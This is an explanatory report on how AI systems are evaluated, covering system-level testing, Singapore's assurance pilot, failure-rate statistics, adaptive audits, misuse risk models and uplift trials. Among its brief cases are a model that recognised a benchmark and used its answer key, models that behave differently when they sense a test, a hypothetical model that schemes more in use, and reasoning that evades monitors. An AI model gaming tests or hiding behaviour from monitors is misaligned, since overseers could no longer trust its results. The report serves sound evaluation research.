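The effects can build up as each component passes its output to the next, which Neumann and Singh call a cascade. In their example, a company runs a mental health chatbot for its staff, and an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis and triggers an intervention plan. An open-weight language model then writes a therapeutic reply for a crisis, and the company files a formal report about the employee, who may only have had a stressful day.

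The language model's reply was reasonable given its input, so testing the model alone would reveal no fault. Testing the finished chatbot might show that it overreacts, but wouldn't show whether the database, the classifier or the plan caused this.

Compressing a model, by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them, makes it cheaper to run but can also change its behaviour. If the company that hosts the model compresses it, the application's builder may not know that the weights differ from those the developer tested. Instructions from different companies can also conflict. For example, the application's builder may instruct the model to discuss a topic that the developer trained it to avoid.

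Filters can cause failures as well as prevent them. A filter that blocks talk of drugs may suit a shop's chatbot but would make a hospital's chatbot useless. The AI Verify Foundation likewise reports that companies can't simply copy guardrails from one setting to another, a lesson from another customer-service chatbot whose testers covered religious, racial, political and royal sensitivities.

Neumann and Singh give no measurements, so their paper doesn't show how often cascades cause harm. Testing every combination of components would be impractical, because even six components with three versions each make 729 possible systems. It is more realistic to test the complete system, then check the points inside it where an error would matter most.

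At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, the firm Softserve tested an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. It first compared the final output with a medical expert's answers. It then compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with the expert's list of facts. Finally, it ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and checked the resulting recommendation. If the facts are right but the application's recommendation is wrong, the fault must come after the extraction.

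The two extra tests needed only simple scripts, so they didn't depend on another language model's judgment. They also avoided a weakness of general summary-quality scores, which may give every fact equal weight. A colonoscopy summary that gives the wrong number of polyps can be useless even if everything else in it is accurate.

### What to hand over and when to test again

Usually no single company can see the whole system. The developer knows how it trained the model, the host knows whether it compressed the weights, and the application's builder knows which instructions and documents it added. Neumann and Singh point out that open weights don't solve this, because the software around them may still be secret.

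A developer should therefore pass on what others can't easily find out. That includes the exact checkpoint it tested, how it screened the training data, any known defects, and its test results, along with the prompts, formats and safeguards used in the tests. It should also list the permitted uses and the risks it did not test. An employer learns little from being told that a model passed a bias test unless it knows which groups, languages and tasks the test covered. Companies that use the model should also report faults to the developer, since a fault that one company finds may affect everyone else who uses the model.

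Piorkowski and colleagues expect a good record of a model's risks to save later users a lot of work, because a company that puts the same model to a second use would have to examine only the new use and its context. This is reasonable for facts about the model's history, such as whether the developer removed abusive text from the training data, but less reliable for the model's behaviour. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between AI supply chains and a blended soup, in which it may be impossible to tell which ingredient tastes wrong. A base model's record also goes out of date especially quickly, because post-training changes the model's behaviour before most people use it.

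The changes below call for new tests, though not always for a completely new plan.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Refusals, dangerous abilities and accuracy in the intended use |
| Compression or a new model version | A sample of all earlier tests, then full tests wherever results changed |
| New documents or search | Accuracy, leaks, hidden instructions and access to dangerous knowledge |
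| New tools or permissions | The agent's actions in an isolated copy of the system |
| New instructions or filters | Harmful replies and wrongful refusals |
| New users, country or language | Bias, local norms and the choice of risks itself |

Fine-tuning deserves the most caution because it alters the weights. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, warns that even small changes to an application, including fine-tuning by a customer, can have unpredictable effects and may override built-in safety features. A customer may therefore override these features unintentionally.

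A system may need retesting even if its software hasn't changed. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the data a system receives can shift, users adapt to its outputs, and people find new uses for it. For example, a help-desk chatbot tested on questions about deliveries may start to get questions about debt. The British government's guidance on hiring tools, DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, includes bias audits and performance tests, and recommends repeating many of its checks at several stages between procurement and live operation.

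### What Singapore's application tests found

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, is one of the better-documented attempts to test applications in this way. It matched 17 companies and public bodies with 16 testing firms, together drawn from nine countries and territories. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for the public. The rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

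The participants were most concerned about ordinary errors. According to the AI Verify Foundation, inaccurate or incomplete output was a priority for at least 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were each priorities for at least nine. Testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, used data made for the particular use for nine, and deliberately attacked seven. They ran standard benchmarks on only five, mainly for general risks such as toxic content.

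This suggests that companies can answer few of their questions about their own products with standard benchmarks. The Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may fail once a company adds its own data, filters or longer conversations. But the pilot can't show that tests of the underlying models are unnecessary, because it excluded them by design. A company that wants a better chatbot also has little reason to look for dangerous abilities that its customers would never use.

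The most common difficulty was finding or generating test data, which was a problem for 13 of the 17 projects. Historical records often needed new labels from experts, and confidentiality sometimes prevented testers from accessing the data or even the application. Most testers used language models to judge the outputs, usually with human reviewers checking the models' judgments. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, so fairly small organisations can run tests of this kind.

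The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows how companies choose and run tests, but not how often the applications failed or whether testing made them safer.

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025) reported that the sandbox would add AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection to the pilot's scope. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest 13 projects included a hiring agent, a legal research tool and a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance. Singapore also announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms, which should help companies judge whether a tester is competent.

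Small samples were a weakness of the pilot. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. If a failure occurs once in a thousand conversations, 300 independent tests have about a 74% chance of missing it. Automation may help. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* summarises a separate government trial with Google in which AI agents tested chatbots on a large scale in several languages, with some errors.

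Even the specialists can underestimate how many tests they need. In the pilot's report, the firm Guardrails AI states that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. If the tests are independent, it takes about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, there is a 37% chance that the failure won't appear.

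## Turning test results into estimates of risk

Even a good test gives only a failure rate. To estimate risk, someone also has to work out how often people will use the system and what happens when it fails. The expected harm over a given period is:

expected harm = Σ (*N* × *p* × *c* × *s*)

The sum runs over all the uses. For each use, *N* is the number of times people use the system that way, *p* is the probability that the system fails, *c* is the probability that a failure causes harm, and *s* is the average severity of that harm.

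Suppose a help-desk chatbot answers a million questions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. If 5% of the wrong answers cost someone money, and the average loss is $40, the expected harm is $40,000 a year. A coding agent built on the same base model does 10,000 tasks a year and fails in only 0.1% of them. But one failure in ten damages a live system, at an average cost of $500,000, so the expected harm is $500,000 a year. The agent's expected harm is more than twelve times the chatbot's, even though it fails a twentieth as often and does a hundredth as many tasks.

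| Term | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of uses | Usage logs and forecasts |
| Probability of failure | Tests, if they resemble real use |
| Probability that a failure causes harm | Incident records, and trials that include the people and checks around the system |
| Severity | Insurance claims, accident records and expert estimates |

Testing a model mainly measures the second term. The developer of a base model can't know the first term, and can measure the second only on trial versions of what others may build. The sum also leaves out any use that nobody considered when choosing which risks to test for.

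Because this formula gives an average, it also counts a thousand accidents that each kill one person the same as a single accident that kills a thousand, though a government may be far more worried about the second. For misuse, the terms have to be defined differently, because the model may work exactly as the attacker wants. They become how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

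### What a clean set of tests shows

Suppose a system passes every one of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

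After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. That means up to 10,000 failures a day if people use the system 10 million times a day, or up to one a day if they use it 1,000 times. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. The same results can therefore be good enough for a small trial but far too weak for a widely used product.

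A tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure to get the bound down to one in a million. If a person took one minute to mark each answer, the marking would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The tester must also start the count again for a new model or a different design.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 3,000 tests gives a bound of 0.16%. Marking errors matter too. If an automated marker wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 answers, it will produce about 300 false alarms in 3 million tests, and someone will have to check them all.

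### Tests that don't resemble use, and tests that resemble each other

The rule of three holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose all 3,000 tests are in English, but 5% of users write in Malay and the system fails 10% of the time in Malay. Those users alone bring the overall failure rate to 0.5%, five times the calculated upper bound of 0.1%. More tests in English could lower the calculated bound, but they wouldn't correct this error.

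It also assumes that the tests are independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) shows that they can be far from independent. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times.

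The researchers, who work at Google, measured consistency as well as ordinary accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is:

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from *c*. With five correct answers out of six, accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four variants gives the probability that all 16 attempts in a family are correct.

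The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, consistency, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, in single-try accuracy, but 29.4 points behind in consistency. Consistency matters to anyone building an agent that calls a model many times in one task, because one error can spoil the whole task.

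These rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed. This makes the set harder for models than it looks. People also made some mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the original questions (one per family).

The results also show that repeating a test can add little information. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors were independent, it would get all four attempts at a question right about 91.5% of the time, but it did so 97.5% of the time. It mostly failed the same few questions every time, so its 3,264 answers contain little more information about new questions than 544 answers would.

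Close variants overlap less than repeated attempts. Among the top 12 models, the correlation between results within a family was between 0.09 and 0.20. A standard correction for groups of *m* related tests with correlation *r* is:

effective number of tests = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If 3,000 tests come in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.20 within each group, they provide as much information as about 1,875 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.16%. If the 3,000 tests are 500 questions asked six times each, and the model always gives the same answer to a repeated question, they provide only as much information as 500 tests, and the upper bound is 0.6%.

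Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and models rarely failed on the other three. A company that uses a second model to check the first therefore can't simply multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Two models that each miss 2% of problems will both miss the same problem 0.04% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 2% of the time if they are not.

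Marking also adds uncertainty. A second AI judge rated about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct, which is about 0.3% of all the answers. That hardly affects a comparison between scores of 80% and 92%, but it is three times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 tests without a failure.

### Testers who adapt

Good testers don't pick questions at random. When they find a weakness, they look for more like it, and they stop when they think they have seen enough. This finds faults efficiently, but it makes ordinary statistical estimates unreliable. Suppose a system fails once in a thousand uses, and a tester keeps going until the system passes 3,000 tests in a row. Any given set of 3,000 tests has a 5% chance of containing no failures, but a tester who continues for long enough will eventually get such a run.

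*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) offers a solution that treats an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system performs below a required level on some group of inputs. If the system meets that level for every group, no betting strategy can make a profit on average.

Suppose the system must be right at least 90% of the time in every group, and the auditor bets that it is right only 70% of the time in one of them. Each test in that group multiplies the auditor's money by the probability of the result if accuracy is 70%, divided by its probability if accuracy is 90%. A failure multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1, or 3. A success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the true accuracy is exactly 90%, the expected multiplier is 1, so the auditor breaks even on average.

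The chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is then at most one in 20. An auditor who reaches 20 can therefore conclude that the system falls short in at least one group, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Four failures in nine tests are enough, because they bring the total to about 23. The auditor may switch groups after any result and stop at any time, but must draw cases at random from the chosen group. A collection of attacks written by hand doesn't meet that condition.

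A result is harder to interpret when the auditor finds nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of tests. Evidence against this hypothesis means that the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that a pass shows the system is sound in every group only if the strategy is sure to eventually find a failing group whenever one exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. A weak auditor's failure to find anything is therefore poor evidence of safety.

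In experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. This greatly reduces the work when experts have to mark every answer, but the reduction doesn't extend to very rare failures. The guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share of use, and a backdoor that responds to one obscure phrase would be far below any practical minimum. Betting also doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to show that failures are rarer than one in a million. Someone who bets that the system never fails multiplies their money by 1/(1 − *p*) after each clean test, so they need about 3/*p* clean tests to have 20 times what they started with, which is the same number the rule of three gives.

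### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out from the form of some very specific questions that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, May 2026) cites this case and several others. In one, Anthropic analysed a model's internal activity and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a software engineering benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

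They define the evaluation differential as the difference between how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use:

ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

In one hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer's limit is 10%. If other evidence shows that being tested reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the rate in use is 25%, which exceeds the limit even though the model passed the test.

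Averaging more results can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like and ordinary conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models, scored on an equal mix of both conditions. One always behaves well in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, while the other behaves well half the time in both. Each scores 50%, but the gap between conditions is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. To measure this gap, a tester has to present the same tasks in both conditions and report the results separately.

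Some conclusions hold even if a model behaves very differently in tests than in use. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often it would do so in use is weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false. Such estimates are least reliable for behaviour that a model has reason to hide, such as deception.

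The effect doesn't depend on anything like awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention work by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model's score for flattery differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. The point also applies to base models, because they continue whatever kind of text they get and will continue an exam paper differently from a private email.

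The differential is hard to measure before release because the tester has to guess what ordinary use will look like. Some tasks, such as staged attempts to provoke sabotage, have no everyday equivalent, and for those Vishwarupe and colleagues would label the claim undetermined. Doing so is more honest than reporting a narrow margin of error that covers only chance variation between tests.

### From hacking skill to money lost

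Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities leaves most terms in the expected-harm formula unknown. One way to estimate them is with a scenario model, which breaks a particular kind of harm into steps and assigns a number to each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The research organisation SaferAI led the project.

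In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the annual damage without useful AI:

10 groups × 200 attempts each × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, because the attackers have to complete them all. The researchers gave them a 60% chance of getting into the network, 50% of running their code there, 70% of gaining higher privileges, and so on. The cost per attack is about $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

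The researchers checked the result against outside data. If all such criminals earned about as much as the model implies, total ransom payments would be around $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that one firm recorded for 2024. The check is useful, but it tests only how much ransom each criminal collects. The total would be the same with twice as many attempts and half the chance of success. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which make up most of the damage.

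They then asked how AI would change each number. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for this scenario, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For each factor, the experts considered an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and gave a best guess with a plausible range. In the model, criminals can use the AI without any safeguards, as they could if its weights were public.

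Much of the disagreement was about what holds criminals back. Better AI could bring in many new groups if the barrier is technical skill, but it may bring in few if the barrier is money, organisation and criminal contacts. The benchmarks can't settle this, and some are poor measures of the tasks they are used for. The researchers used Cybench, which tests hacking and cryptography, for ransom negotiation because they had nothing closer.

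Collecting expert estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. They drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated estimates. The table shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for the ransomware scenario.

| Factor | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
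| Criminal groups | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attempts per group each year | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% to 15% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.3m to $1.8m | $0.4m to $1.5m |
| Total annual damage | $9m to $1.7bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

The $102 million figure came from simple multiplication, so it isn't comparable with the simulated results. In those results, the top of the range for total damage with 2025 models is about 200 times the bottom. Ranges this wide are normal when uncertain numbers are multiplied. If four independent factors could each be three times too high or too low, their product could easily be nine times too high or too low.

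Even this range may be too narrow. The human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI would reduce the damage. The researchers attributed this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their tendency to give ranges that were too narrow. The estimates also describe the AI of October 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

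Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The model is more useful for finding where better evidence would help. For instance, nobody publishes reliable figures on how many attempts criminals make, and another hacking benchmark wouldn't provide them.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

A controlled trial can replace some of these guesses with data. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of people access to an AI model and compare their results with those of people without it. They usually call the difference *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers tend to use the word for help that may create risk, while others use it for any improvement in performance.

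The trial with 153 participants that CSIS described is the largest public one on laboratory work of this kind. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such models would help beginners do the work. Of the participants, 77 had access to leading models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

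The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

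Other measures give some sign of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. In a scenario model, that range alone would make the highest estimate of harm 3.5 times the lowest.

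A trial also goes out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required people to pick the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and join them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right fragments but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most lacked the practical skill. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did so.

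The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This weakens the argument that a lack of hands-on skill will always hold beginners back. However, the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so we can't assume that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice. Only a new trial could show how much current models help.

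Most trials stop at written plans, because researchers can't let participants carry out an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that Amazon ran on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers decided beforehand who counted as a non-expert, which steps a plan had to cover and what would count as a meaningful improvement. One group used the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third wrote plans without it and then used it to revise them. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan then judged its accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

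Some plans written with the model contained instructions that the experts rated as highly as a specialist teacher's, but the study confirmed a meaningful improvement only for radiological weapons. Good instructions are therefore not enough to show uplift, since people may have been able to find equally useful ones elsewhere. The likelihood of success in such a study is also an expert's opinion. The trial shows whether using the model raises the experts' estimate of that likelihood, and the rest of the risk estimate has to come from a scenario model.

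The risk estimate also depends on the comparison group. The company Reflection compared a pre-launch version of its Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, in a small trial where beginners planned how to reconstruct a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the aim was to estimate how much risk the release would add. A trial like this can find no added risk even if both models would help a beginner much more than an internet search would.

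### Whether to set numerical limits

Most developers now set limits on abilities and add particular safeguards if tests suggest that a model has reached one. Murray and colleagues object that this approach never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. If developers instead set a limit on expected harm, they could compare safeguards in the same units. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation gradually moved from descriptions to numbers, partly for this reason.

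Numbers also make disagreements easier to resolve. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may mean very different things. If one expects 15 criminal groups to use a model and the other expects 60, they can look for evidence on that point. Judgments expressed in words contain the same assumptions, but readers can't easily see them.

The argument against reporting a single figure is that it looks far more certain than it is. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for the ransomware scenario. The simulation with 2025 models gave a most likely value of about $103 million and a 95th percentile of $1.7 billion. A developer could pass or fail depending on which figure it reported, and would have a reason to choose the lower one.

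Nuclear power and aviation are also imperfect guides to estimating AI risk. Engineers in those industries can test parts thousands of times and study decades of accidents, while an AI model may be in use for only a few months before a new version replaces it. Attackers, unlike metal fatigue, adapt to defences, and there are no recorded AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a frequency.

The objection is strong against using a single number to decide whether to release a model, but much weaker against publishing estimates with their ranges and assumptions. If a safeguard halves the chance of success in every plausible version of a scenario, it halves the expected harm in that scenario, whatever the total is. A limit could also apply to the upper end of the range, so that a developer with poor evidence would have to collect more or add safeguards. For now, though, the upper end depends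 heavily on which experts someone asks.

### What OpenAI estimates

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, says that OpenAI estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for three categories of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This appears to be something like the expected-harm formula. OpenAI is still developing a method for a fourth category, harmful manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful there than tests beforehand.

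The document contains no probability estimates. It gives figures for severity in its definition of systemic risk, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Otherwise, it relies on tiers that describe what a model can do. In biology, for example, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

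These tiers mostly describe abilities, so they give little information about how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed. OpenAI may estimate those things internally, but outsiders haven't seen any such estimates and can't check them. SaferAI's researchers, by contrast, published their estimates but advised people not to base decisions on them.

The two also count harm differently. In the ransomware scenario, total losses could exceed $1 billion a year without any single attack costing more than a few million. None of these attacks would reach a limit of $1 billion per incident, although OpenAI's second tier for cyberattacks does cover models that help small groups scale up existing kinds of attack.

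OpenAI deals with uncertainty mainly by assigning models to tiers cautiously. It treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and it doesn't require a precise probability. But it only determines when stronger safeguards are needed. To decide whether those safeguards are good enough, OpenAI still has to judge how much risk remains, and its framework gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

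## Carrying test results over from one architecture to another

Developers now replace their models every few months, and a new model may have a different architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts). Whether an old test remains usable depends on what it examines.

A new architecture can make one kind of test unusable without affecting the others. Behavioural tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tests of internal activity use the numbers that pass between the network's layers, so they depend on its layout. Tests of written reasoning use the text a model produces as it works towards its answer.

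### Text models

Researchers built most current tests for the dense transformer, whose attention layers let each token draw on every earlier token. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, so testers can compare the probabilities of whole answers without having the model generate a reply.

A mixture of experts also predicts one token at a time, so the same behavioural tests work on it. Tests of internal activity need more changes, because two tokens may pass through different experts, and measurements from one expert are missing for any tokens the router sent only to others. Some tests should also run under realistic load. In some implementations each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, so one user's requests can affect how the model processes another's.

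Instead of using attention, a state-space model keeps a running summary of the text, called the state, and updates it with each token. A transformer's record of earlier tokens grows with the text, but the state stays the same size, so a state-space model has to discard more as the text gets longer. Hybrid models add some attention layers to recover exact recall. Testers can use the same short questions for both designs, but they have to rebuild their tests of long documents. If a model can repeat one password from 1,000 tokens ago, that is little evidence that it can repeat forty spread across 200,000 tokens. Companies also put standing instructions at the start of a session, so another useful test is whether the model still follows them at the end of a very long one.

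A diffusion language model starts with masked or noisy text and fills in many positions at once, over several passes. Testers can still grade its finished answers if they fix the number of passes, since that number affects quality. But the model doesn't produce the next-token probabilities that testers add up to score cloze questions. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* explains that perplexity, a standard measure of prediction, works for any next-token model whatever its architecture, but not directly for models that fill in masked words. Testers have to approximate it for those models. They also need new attacks, because a user can fix the end of a reply and have the model fill in the beginning. Results about post-training may not carry over either. In the *SwaFlow* experiment, the same instruction training raised the accuracy of a small flow model and lowered that of an ordinary model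 of the same size.

Some experimental models reason by passing internal numbers through the network repeatedly instead of writing out steps, so a monitor that checks written reasoning for signs of cheating has nothing to read. Ordinary models pose a milder form of the same problem. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on data that Anthropic published in December, describes OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining improves. It adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. A monitor's success at catching cheating in one model is therefore weak evidence that it will catch cheating in the next, even if both have the same architecture.

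| Design | Tests that still work | Tests to rebuild | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | Graded answers, answer probabilities, agent tasks | Tests of internal activity, for each new set of weights | None because of the design |
| Mixture of experts | Graded answers, answer probabilities, agent tasks | Tests of internal activity, to allow for routing | Measurements that assume every token uses every weight |
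| State-space or hybrid | Short questions, answer probabilities | Long documents and long sessions | Maps of attention, in layers that have none |
| Diffusion | Graded answers | Answer probabilities, attacks that supply part of a reply | Exact next-token loss |
| Reasoning without text | Graded answers | Searches for hidden steps in internal activity | Monitors that read reasoning |
| Proteins or machine measurements | Accuracy on held-out data | Nearly all tests of harm | Refusal tests, written questions |

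### Models of machine measurements and proteins

Toto, a base model from the software company Datadog, forecasts measurements of computer systems, such as request times and disk use. It doesn't refuse requests or write out its reasoning, so a tester can only check its forecasts and examine its internal computations.

In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) used linear probes to examine Toto. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal activity while the model's weights stay fixed. A good score may mean that the model has learned something about the label, or that the label is obvious from the input. The researchers therefore trained other models directly on the raw measurements and also ran probes on a copy of Toto with random weights. They repeated the comparison on five splits of the data. The table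 gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Label | Probe on Toto | Best model trained on raw input | Probe on Toto with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 |
| Part of the computer system | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 |
| Number of parallel measurements | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 |

Only the first two labels were consistently easier to read from Toto than from its input. Someone who saw only the probe's result of 0.484 might have concluded that Toto had knowledge of computer systems, even though a probe on the raw data did just as well.

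The researchers then checked whether changing Toto's internal activity would change its forecasts. For 40 calm stretches of data, they blended in activity from series about to have a burst. The probe's prediction of a burst rose more than when they blended in activity from randomly chosen series, but Toto's forecasts were not consistently burstier. The random series also differed in other ways, which might have hidden an effect, but a more closely matched experiment on another forecasting model, MOMENT, had a similar result. A probe can evidently detect information that has little influence on what the model does.

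MOMENT has a different design, so Mavani and colleagues had to fit new probes for it and intervene at a different layer. Even on Toto, a probe trained to predict how far parallel measurements would move together did worse on outside datasets than always guessing the average. Toto may still represent that information when it processes those datasets, but finding out would require fitting a new probe. A probe for deception in a language model deserves the same suspicion until testers have checked it on the new model and on the kind of text it will be used on.

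A test can carry over from one architecture to another and give a different result, as happened with protein models. Maiwald and colleagues filtered and retrained protein models much as O'Brien and colleagues did with text models, but tested them on predicting viral proteins instead of answering written questions. The text models resisted retraining, while the largest protein model regained the ability with little compute. A developer can therefore borrow a test plan from another architecture, but has to run the test on its own model. It also has to decide what the result means for safety, since good predictions of viral proteins don't establish that anyone could use the model to design a virus.

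### The number of combinations

Suppose a government institute wants to cover four sequence designs (transformer, state-space, hybrid and diffusion), each in a dense and a mixture version. It also wants to cover three sizes, three kinds of post-training and ten uses:

4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 720 combinations

720 × 3,000 = 2.16 million tests

It takes 3,000 tests without a failure to bound a failure rate at 0.1%. Marking the answers for all the combinations, at a minute each, would take about 18 years of full-time work. Many of these combinations will never exist, but the institute would still need a way to reduce the number it tests.

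The institute could share tests between uses. It could give each of the 72 models 3,000 general tests, then add 300 specific tests for each of the 720 combinations of model and use, for a total of 432,000 tests. This assumes that a model fails the general tests at the same rate whatever its use. Where that is wrong, the institute can rely only on the 300 specific tests, which bound the failure rate at 1%.

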